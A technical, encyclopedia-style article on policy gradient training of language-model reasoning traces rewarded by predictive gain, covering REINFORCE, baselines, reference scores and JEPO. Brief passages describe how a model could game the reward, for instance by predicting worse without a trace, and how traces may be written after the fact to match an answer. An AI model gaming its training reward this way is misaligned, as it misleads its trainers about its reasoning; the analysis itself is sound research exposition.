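# Policy gradient training of reasoning traces rewarded by predictive gain

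## Language models, reasoning traces and policy gradients

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Policy gradient training with predictive gain teaches such a model to reason before it predicts. The model first writes a passage of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, and then assigns a probability to the target, a text that its trainers already have. The predictive gain is how much the trace raises the target's probability, measured on a logarithmic scale. When a trace raises that probability, training makes similar traces more likely. Nobody has to mark an answer right or wrong, so the target can be a long proof or the next paragraph of a web page. The tokens in a trace are drawn at random, and the usual way of training neural networks does not work through a random draw. Policy gradients do, but the training signal they provide is quite noisy.

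### Tokens, log-probability and teacher forcing

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens in a huge body of text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same on a smaller set of chosen texts, such as answers to questions.

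The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward: a text of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-151}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a context $x$ (the question or preceding text) and a target $y$,

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

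where $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before it. If a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is −2.3. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Log-probability also has a reading as a length. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, treat the negative log-probability as a coding cost, the number of nats that a code built on the model's predictions needs to encode the target.

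Scoring a known text is much faster than generating a new one, because scoring 500 tokens takes a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), while generating 500 tokens takes 500 passes in sequence. One pass is enough for scoring because it produces a next-token distribution at every position of the input. To score a target, a program feeds in the context followed by the target's tokens, looks up the probability the model assigned to each target token, and adds the logarithms. In this method, called teacher forcing, each prediction is conditioned on the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have predicted different ones.

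### Traces, and why sampling blocks backpropagation

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a trace with the school problem of finding the constant $c$ in a circle's equation that gives the circle a radius of 1. The model completes the square, finds that the squared radius is $34 - c$, and sets this equal to 1. These written steps are the trace $z$, and the target is the answer, "33". Papers also call the trace a chain of thought, a thought or a rationale.

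Traces help because the network does a fixed amount of computation per token. Viteri and colleagues explain that a model may not be able to solve a hard problem in the forward passes it makes while reading the question, and each token of a trace adds another pass. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to add numbers of up to five digits. With traces it reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds of training, while a version trained on the answers alone reached 76.3%.

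Good traces are scarce, however. People publish questions with answers far more often than they publish the working, and Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, note that writing such reasoning by hand is expensive. They therefore treat the trace as a latent variable, a quantity that the data do not show. The probability of the target is then an average over every trace that the model might write:

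$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

No computer can carry out this sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ traces of length 100. A program can instead sample a few traces and measure how well each one works.

The central technical problem is that sampling a token is not a smooth operation. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, uses the chain rule to calculate how much a tiny change in each parameter would change the output, which requires every step from parameter to output to be smooth. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.600 and the program picks "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that value. Raising the probability to 0.601 changes the token in only one draw out of 1,000, but that change may alter everything the model writes afterwards. The derivative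 of the sampled token is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump, so it cannot be used to decide which way to move the parameters.

One way around this is to replace the discrete token with a continuous blend of tokens during training. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) surveys such relaxations, which allow ordinary backpropagation but give biased gradients for the discrete model. The other way is to use policy gradients. As *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) observes, the outcomes of a discrete distribution change in jumps, but their probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, so policy gradients differentiate the probabilities instead of the sampled tokens.

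### The REINFORCE identity

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Here the model is the policy, each token is an action, and one reward $R(z)$ arrives when the trace is complete. Assume for now that the reward does not depend on $\theta$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, R(z).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is $\sum_z R(z)\, \nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)$. In this form it is still a sum over all traces. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, and hence $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Putting this in,

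$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, R(z)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over traces the model generates, so a program can estimate it by sampling. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name REINFORCE for algorithms of this type and proved that their average update lies in a direction that increases expected reward. Statisticians call $\nabla \log p$ the score, so the formula is also called the score-function estimator.

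The formula uses the reward only as a number, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable and could come from a program that runs tests on code. The gradient $\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is exactly the one that supervised training on the trace $z$ would use. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the whole procedure as guess and check, in which the model writes guesses, a reward function scores them, and the model then trains on the guesses with next-token prediction, weighting each one by its score.

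The assumption about $R$ does not hold for predictive gain, because the model that writes the trace also supplies the probability of the target. The full gradient therefore has two terms, and the identity above gives the first, which changes the traces the model writes. The second term changes how the model predicts from a trace.

A case with two possible traces, adapted from Williams's two-action example, shows the noise. The model writes a helpful trace with probability $p$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-p$, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the helpful trace, controls $p$. The score is $1-p$ for the helpful trace and $-p$ for the other. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the reward is the log-probability of the target after the trace, which is −1 nat for the helpful trace and −3 nats for the unhelpful one. The exact gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward, or $0.25 \times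 2 = 0.5$. It is positive, so the helpful trace should become more likely.

If the model samples the helpful trace, the gradient estimate is $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, and the update makes that trace *less* likely. If it samples the unhelpful one, the estimate is $-3 \times (-0.5) = 1.5$. The two estimates average to the true gradient of 0.5, as the identity requires, but their standard deviation is 1.0, twice the gradient. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the gradient takes 100 samples. The first estimate has the wrong sign because log-probabilities are never positive. Plain REINFORCE therefore lowers the probability of nearly every trace it samples, and the model learns only if the probability of bad traces falls faster than that of good ones.

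### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to subtract a constant $b$, the baseline, from the reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the score itself averages to zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the short proof:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big] = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

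Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and $b$ times zero is zero. In the two-trace example, three baselines give these estimates:

| Baseline (nats) | Estimate from the helpful trace | Estimate from the unhelpful trace | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −10 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

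In this example, a baseline equal to the mean reward, −2, removes all the noise. With many possible traces, generally no constant baseline does that. A badly chosen baseline increases the noise, as the last row shows.

The baseline can vary with the context, because Williams's theorem requires only that it be independent of the sampled output, given the parameters and the input. A common choice is the average reward of the other traces that the model wrote for the same context. Including the reward of the trace being scored would break the independence condition. A trace's advantage is its reward minus the baseline.

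### Rewards from a verifier and rewards from a known text

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning computes the reward with a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a sampled answer is correct. In mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Such a coarse reward can have a large effect. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers, the standard network design for language models, to determine whether a string of 50 bits has even or odd parity. A quarter of the training sequences included the running calculation, and the rest gave only the result. After next-token training, the models' most likely output was a bare answer, which was no better than chance. Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward then raised accuracy to 100% almost at once, and the outputs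 grew from 1 token to 50. Answers with the calculation were nearly always right, while bare answers were right half the time, so the reward favoured the long form until it became dominant in the outputs. However, the pre-trained models could already write the correct calculation about a quarter of the time, so reinforcement learning had correct calculations to reinforce from the start.

A 0/1 reward gives a model little to learn from when successes are rare. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) show in *LILO* that a question contributes nothing to the update when its attempts all fail or all succeed, because every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had the same problem in *STaR*, where the model eventually stopped solving new problems during training. They overcame it by showing the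 model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads there.

The alternative is to compute the reward from the probability of the known answer instead of sampling an answer. The simplest such reward is $\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, the log-probability of the target after the trace. Predictive gain subtracts a reference score from this. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that computing it takes only one teacher-forced pass over the target. With this reward, eight traces for a hard problem usually receive eight different scores. A trace that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 1% scores 2.3 nats higher, although an answer sampled after it would still almost certainly be wrong.

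The stronger reason for wanting such a reward is that many kinds of data have no automatic checker but still supply a known text to predict. Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check an answer against the ground truth. Most popular mathematics benchmarks avoid this problem because their answers are integers or short expressions. Judging a proof in ordinary prose has generally required an expert, although software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Essays and open-ended questions have many good answers, and a web page has no question to answer.

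Log-probability measures agreement with one particular wording, so a trace that leads towards a different but equally valid proof can score badly, whereas a verifier accepts any correct answer it can recognise. The model being trained also produces the score. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more open to miscalibration and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. The known text provides some independent evidence, but predicting it well does not show that the reasoning was sound.

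### Origins of the method

The line of work begins in March 2022 with STaR, which fine-tuned a model on its traces that ended in a correct answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues showed that this filtering approximates a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward. In late 2023, Phan and colleagues introduced TRICE, which directly maximized the probability of the answer averaged over traces. In March 2024, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues moved from questions and answers to ordinary web text in *Quiet-STaR*, and in April Viteri and colleagues introduced Markovian training, in which the model predicts the answer from the trace alone. Tang and colleagues introduced JEPO in March 2025. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* followed in June, with a reward of 1 for a trace that leads to a correct guess at the next token and 0 otherwise. *RLP*, in October, instead rewarded the gain in that token's log-probability. VeriFree,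 RLPR, NOVER and VR-CLI, also from 2025, score traces by the probability of a known text too. In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several of these rewards, and in May *GeneralThinker* added a variant that replaces the model's own answer with the true one and scores the true answer's log-likelihood after the sampled reasoning.

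## How predictive gain scores a trace

Predictive gain is the difference between two log-probabilities of the same target. For a context $x$, a trace $z$ and a target $y$, the reward is

$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - s(x, y),$$

where $s(x, y)$ is the reference score. In the simplest case the reference score is $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the target when it follows the context directly. The gain is then the logarithm of a ratio, and it measures how many times more probable the target becomes once the model has read the trace.

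A training program computes the gain in five steps:

1. It samples a trace from the model, given the context.
2. It appends the true target to the context and the trace.
3. It scores the target in one teacher-forced pass, leaving the trace's own tokens out of the sum.
4. It scores the same target under the reference.
5. It subtracts the reference score.

When the model writes several traces for one context, the program repeats the first three steps for each trace. A no-trace reference is the same for all of them, so the program needs to calculate it only once.

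The target in the earlier circle problem is "33". Suppose the model gives this answer a probability of 0.05 without a trace, and writes three traces. Trace A completes the square correctly, trace B sets up the right equation but stops early, and trace C contains a sign error that leads to a different number.

| Trace | Probability of the target | Ratio to 0.05 | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 8 | 2.08 |
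| B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

The gain has an upper limit but no lower limit. A trace that made the answer certain would gain 3.00 nats, the logarithm of 20, while a trace that cut the answer's probability to one in a million would lose 10.8 nats.

### Choosing the target

The smallest possible target is a single token, as in *RLP*. The method can in principle be applied at every position in a document, but the experiments used one randomly chosen token per document. A drawback of single-token targets is that many tokens can be predicted without reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues give the example of "the person is run-", where "ing" almost certainly follows, so reasoning can hardly improve the prediction.

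Quiet-STaR scores several of the true tokens that follow the trace, so the reward depends less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what comes after. Scoring more than one token improved results by 0.3% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and by 3.1% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Scoring more than two tokens brought no further improvement, although the researchers thought the traces looked more coherent.

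When the training data are question-answer pairs, the target is the reference answer. Viteri and colleagues trained on such pairs and on Wikipedia text. For Wikipedia, the model reads 200 tokens, writes a 50-token trace, and predicts the next 100 tokens of the text.

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a much longer target, the whole next chapter of a novel. The context contains a sketch of the story, a summary of the earlier chapters, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The trace ends in a detailed plan, and the predictor receives the plan but not the reasoning before it. Because the synopsis is already in the context, the reward reflects only what the plan adds to it.

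The log-probability of a target is a sum over its tokens, so longer targets produce rewards of greater magnitude and count for more in training, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues note. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. It changes how much each example counts relative to others, but not the ranking of traces for the same target.

Gurung and Lapata's reward, VR-CLI, uses the percentage fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If $g$ is the total gain in nats and $|y|$ is the number of tokens, the fall is $1 - e^{-g/|y|}$. A 1% fall over a chapter of 2,000 tokens corresponds to a total gain of about 20 nats, even if no single token became much easier to predict. The reward is 0 for a fall below 0.05%, 0.5 for a fall between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 between 1% and 2%, and 1 above that. The low first threshold gives the model something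 to learn from early in training, when large improvements are rare.

### Choosing the reference

In *RLP* the reference is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a trace. The copy starts out identical to the model. After each training step, its parameters $\phi$ move a thousandth of the way towards the model's current parameters $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta.$$

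At this rate, the influence of any one step on the copy halves about every 693 updates. The lag is a compromise between a frozen copy, which would fall too far behind the model for a meaningful comparison, and no lag, which *RLP* warns would shrink the gain towards zero and invite degenerate strategies. For example, the model could get worse at predicting *without* a trace, which would increase the gain without improving the reasoning. A lagged copy slows this down but cannot rule it out, since the copy eventually inherits the change.

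The lag also means that the gain measures two things at once:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\phi(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\phi(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the trace, and the second is what the model has learned about the target since the copy was made. If the lagged copy gave the answer "33" a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.05, every trace in the example would score 0.22 nats higher without being any better.

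Gurung and Lapata avoid this mixture by using a frozen model to score the chapter with and without the plan, so any difference between the two scores comes from the plan. The reference never changes and can be computed for the whole dataset before training begins. However, the predictor does not learn to make better use of plans.

Markovian training uses a frozen model too, but lets it reason. Viteri and colleagues have the untrained model write its own trace $z'$ and predict the target from that trace, while the trained model predicts from $z$. Neither prediction has access to the question:

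$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid z) - \log p'(y \mid z').$$

A gain of zero here means that the trained model's trace and prediction are together only as good as the untrained model's. The gain doesn't measure whether reasoning is better than no reasoning. The reference also depends partly on chance, because the frozen model writes one trace per batch, and that trace may be unusually good or bad.

Secondary accounts of Quiet-STaR often give it a no-trace reference, but the formula in the paper is different. At position $j$ in the text, the reward is

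$$r_j = \log p_j^{\text{talk}}(X) - \log \overline{p}_j^{\text{talk}}(X),$$

where $X$ stands for the true tokens that follow and the bar marks an average over the traces sampled at that position. Each trace thus competes with the other traces, and what the formula subtracts is a baseline in the usual sense of policy gradients. The no-trace prediction has a different role. A small network called the mixing head blends the predictions made with and without the trace, and $p^{\text{talk}}$ is the probability under this blend. Zelikman and colleagues did try the plain difference between predicting with and without a trace. It worked well, but comparing several traces beat it by roughly 0.5% on GSM8K and 3% on CommonsenseQA.

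The formula leaves one ambiguity. As printed, it takes the logarithm of an average probability, whereas elsewhere the paper describes subtracting the mean reward, which would be an average of logarithms. The two can disagree about the sign, as the three traces show when the probabilities stay fixed and only the subtracted quantity changes:

| Quantity subtracted | Its value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
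| Nothing | 0 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −3.91 |
| No-trace score (probability 0.05) | −3.00 | 2.08 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| Score with a frozen model's trace (probability 0.10, say) | −2.30 | 1.39 | 0.00 | −1.61 |
| Mean of the three log-probabilities | −2.38 | 1.46 | 0.07 | −1.54 |
| Logarithm of the mean probability | −1.75 | 0.84 | −0.55 | −2.16 |

Trace A's reward is 1.39 nats higher than trace B's in every row, so a reference shared by all the traces shifts their rewards equally, and the shift cancels when training compares the traces with one another. The shift does matter if a method treats positive and negative rewards differently. Quiet-STaR excludes negative rewards from its policy gradient loss for stability, so it would reinforce trace B slightly under one reading of the formula and not at all under the other.

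*OPERA* (2026) takes a baseline score of the reference response just after the token that opens the reasoning, before the model has written any, and scores the response again after each step. The reward counts how many self-reflection steps raised the score and ignores the size of each increase, to keep the model from exploiting small fluctuations.

### Expected gain as a reduction in cross-entropy

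A single gain depends on which target happened to follow. To judge a trace fairly, one has to average over the targets that could have followed. Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of targets in the data. The cross-entropy of a predictor $q$ is its average negative log-probability on targets from that distribution:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, q) = -\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log q(y).$$

Pre-training minimizes this same quantity. The first proposition in *RLP* states that, for a fixed context and trace, the expected gain equals the reduction in cross-entropy that the trace brings about. Write $\bar p$ for the reference model. The proof substitutes the definition of the gain and splits the average in two:

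$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[r(z)] &= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[\log \bar p(y \mid x)\big] \\
&= -\mathrm{CE}\big(p^*, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(p^*, \bar p(\cdot \mid x)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

*RLP* proves this for one token, but nothing in the argument depends on the target's length.

Averaging over $p^*(y \mid x)$ with the trace held fixed is valid only if the trace contains no information about the actual target beyond what $x$ provides. This holds in *RLP* because the model writes the trace from the preceding text alone. It would fail for the traces that STaR produced by showing the model the correct answer, since those traces partly reveal the target.

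The gain on a single continuation can be far from a trace's expected gain. Suppose a text continues with the result of a fair coin flip, and without a trace the model gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. A trace that confidently predicts heads changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The gain is then 0.59 nats if the text continues with "heads" and −1.61 nats if it continues with "tails". The trace gets a positive reward half the time, but its expected gain is −0.51 nats, so the model would do better on average without it. A passage of ordinary text usually comes with only one continuation, so training scores traces against a single sample and relies on many different passages to average out the chance variation.

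The identity also limits the expected gain to the difference between the reference's cross-entropy and that of the true distribution $p^*$, because no predictor can have a lower cross-entropy than $p^*$. This limit is large where the model predicts badly without a trace and falls to zero where its predictions already match $p^*$.

### The gain as information about the target

When the reference is the same model without a trace, the gain has the form $\log \frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$, which *LegalΔ* (2025), a paper on training models in legal reasoning, identifies as the pointwise mutual information between the trace and the answer. It is positive if the trace makes the answer more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the two are unrelated. The reward in *LegalΔ* differs slightly from this quantity because it averages the network's unnormalized output scores, which adds a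 term that can rise while the answer's probability stays the same.

The information reading is puzzling if taken literally, because the model writes the trace from the context alone, using random draws unrelated to the target, so the trace cannot contain anything about the target that the context lacks. More generally, by the data processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with something else. Zelikman and colleagues accept that traces would therefore not help a model that already predicted text optimally.

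The way out is to take the predictor's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, but any realistic reader predicts far better from the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the set achieves,

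$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

and the usable information in $X$ is the fall in this uncertainty compared with having no input, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. Decryption can raise usable information from almost nothing to a large value. A useful trace does the same kind of work through the extra forward passes that its tokens provide. In the wording of *Data Checklist* (2024), such processing does not create new information and "can only make existing information more usable".

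Unlike usable information, predictive gain can be negative on average, because it relies on one particular model, which may be unable to ignore a bad trace. Xu and colleagues' definition keeps usable information from being negative by requiring that the observer always be able to ignore the input. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a version for single examples, which can be negative even though the average cannot. Gurung and Lapata measured an average improvement of −0.06% before training, so the first plans made the next chapter slightly harder to predict. Zelikman and colleagues expected early traces to make prediction worse because the model had never seen text interrupted in this way, and they introduced the mixing head to reduce this effect.

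### What a positive gain does not show

A false trace can have a positive gain. If the next sentence of a web page repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a trace that recalls the myth makes that sentence more probable, and a trace that corrects the myth may well make it less probable.

Even a correct target is weak evidence of correct reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found many invalid traces with correct answers on iGSM, a benchmark of generated grade-school problems with reference solutions. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned small models to write traces before answering questions, and found that answer and trace were both correct in only 2.5% of cases on the MARCO dataset and 22.61% on bAbI. Models trained on correct answers with incorrect traces still answered well, though less accurately. These experiments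 did not use predictive gain as a reward, but a reward based only on the target cannot distinguish such traces from sound ones.

A positive gain also does not show that the stated reasons produced the prediction. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on questions that require combining several facts. Keeping only the last line of the trace left accuracy within 2.0 points of the full trace, while removing that line lowered accuracy by between 2.9 and 8.5 points. When the right answer inside a trace was replaced with a wrong one, the models often copied the wrong one. If the same pattern holds in the circle problem, most of trace A's 2.08 nats would come from its closing statement that $c$ is 33, and the algebra above it would matter mainly because it led the model to write that line.

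A stricter reference might correct for this. *REV* (2022), a method for evaluating written explanations, gives an explanation credit only for what it adds to a vacuous one that already leads to the answer. If the bare sentence "the answer is 33" gave the target a probability of 0.38, trace A would gain only 0.05 nats. This makes sense for judging explanations of a known answer, but it would be a poor training reward here. The model does not know the answer when it starts writing, and the trace is mainly meant to find it.

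The model may also work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace to match. Viteri and colleagues concede that their training does not exclude this, since it only requires the trace to be enough to predict the answer. A no-trace reference from the current model offers some protection, because a model that can already answer directly has a high reference score and little left to gain. In Markovian training the predictor never sees the question, so a trace written after the fact can earn the full reward.

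## Training the trace and the prediction together

In most of these methods, one network generates the trace and scores the target, so the REINFORCE identity gives only part of the gradient. The other part trains the model to predict the target better from the traces it already generates.

### A gradient with two terms

Leave the reference score aside for the moment. The quantity to maximize is then the target's log-probability, averaged over the traces that the model writes:

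$$J(\theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two sums:

$$\nabla J = \sum_z \nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) + \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Replacing $\nabla p$ with $p\, \nabla \log p$ in the first sum turns both into averages over sampled traces:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{trace term}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}_{\text{prediction term}}\big].$$

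The trace term is the REINFORCE gradient, with the target's log-probability as the reward. It changes which traces the model writes. The prediction term is the SFT gradient on the target, with the sampled trace in the context. Tang and colleagues note that the formula reduces to ordinary SFT when there is no trace. With traces, the model trains on the same target after many different traces, which change as it learns.

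Once the trace is fixed, computing the target's probability requires no sampling, so backpropagation can compute the prediction term directly. For the trace term, the program multiplies $\log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ by the reward and applies a stop-gradient to the reward, so that backpropagation treats it as a constant.

Subtracting a frozen reference score adds no term to the gradient, because the score's own gradient is zero. If the reference were instead the current model's no-trace score, and the program differentiated it too, the gradient would gain a third term, $-\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which would train the model to predict badly without a trace. *RLP* avoids this by passing no gradient through its reference.

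### The trace as a hidden variable

The average log-probability is not the quantity that maximum-likelihood training would choose. With the trace as a hidden variable, maximum likelihood would raise the logarithm of the target's average probability over traces. Its gradient has no simple unbiased estimate from samples, because the averaging happens inside the logarithm. Jensen's inequality connects the two quantities. The logarithm is a concave function, so an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average:

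$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ means the probability averaged over traces, not the score of a target that directly follows the question.

Suppose the model writes only traces A, B and C for the circle problem, each a third of the time. The two sides are then −2.38 and −1.75 nats, as in the earlier table, and the gap computed from the unrounded values is 0.62 nats.

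The gap has an exact interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over traces once the target is known, is

$$p_\theta(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) = \log \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z \mid x, y)}.$$

When both sides are averaged over the model's traces, the left side is the gap and the right side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's trace distribution to the posterior. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. In the example, each trace has a probability of one third before the answer is known, the posterior probabilities are 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04, and the divergence is again 0.62 nats. The gap closes only if every trace gives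 the target the same probability, which Tang and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The two objectives penalize failures very differently. If trace C gave the answer a probability of one in a million instead of 0.02, the average log-probability would fall by 3.3 nats, while the logarithm of the average probability would fall by only 0.04. Training on the average log-probability therefore strongly discourages traces that make the answer very unlikely, even when the model's other traces work well.

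The averaged probability also applies to self-consistency, a common method in which a program samples many traces with their answers and takes a majority vote. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that each answer's frequency approaches $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the number of samples grows.

### Averaging before the logarithm

JEPO, short for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization, narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities of $n$ traces before taking the logarithm:

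$$\mathcal{L}_n = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \ldots, z_n}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y \mid x, z_i)\Big].$$

This bound is the Jensen bound when $n = 1$. It never falls as $n$ grows, and under mild conditions it approaches $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. In the example, it is −2.38 nats for one trace, −2.07 for two and −1.90 for four, and the limit is −1.75.

Write $p_i$ for the target's probability after trace $z_i$. The gradient estimate again has two terms:

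$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j - \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p_j\Big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x) + \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z_i).$$

The bracket compares the whole group's score with the score it would have without trace $i$. In the prediction term, each trace's weight is its share of the group's total probability, which is a sample version of the posterior. The table below shows the weights for a group of three traces, A, B and C. Its single-trace columns use the average reward of the other two traces as the baseline.

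| Trace | Trace term, single-trace bound | Trace term, group bound | Prediction term, single-trace bound | Prediction term, group bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.40) | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| B (0.10) | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| C (0.02) | −0.77 | −0.37 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Under the group bound, the penalty for a bad trace is small as long as another trace succeeds. The largest possible penalty is $\log \frac{n-1}{n}$, or −0.29 nats in a group of four, whereas the single-trace bound does not limit the penalty. Long targets make the group bound's prediction weights very unequal. If two traces differ by 10 nats over a whole proof, their weights have a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, so the model learns to predict the proof almost entirely from the better trace.

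### JEPO on short answers and on proofs

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. They compared JEPO with reinforcement learning on a 0/1 reward from SymPy, a computer algebra program that can recognise equivalent expressions. Each method sampled four traces per problem. As expected, training on the SymPy reward gave the highest score on the training problems, since the reward was the score itself. On held-out problems, the group version of JEPO did about as well. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 70% accuracy with JEPO, modestly better than with the SymPy reward, although it had also moved further from its starting point.

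The group bound did better than the single-trace bound on the training problems, and going from one to eight traces gave higher accuracy at the same distance from the starting model. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters using four traces per question, found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward when the model gave its most likely answer. They suspect that the plain reward looked weak in the JEPO experiments because answers there were sampled at random. They judged that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile in their setting.

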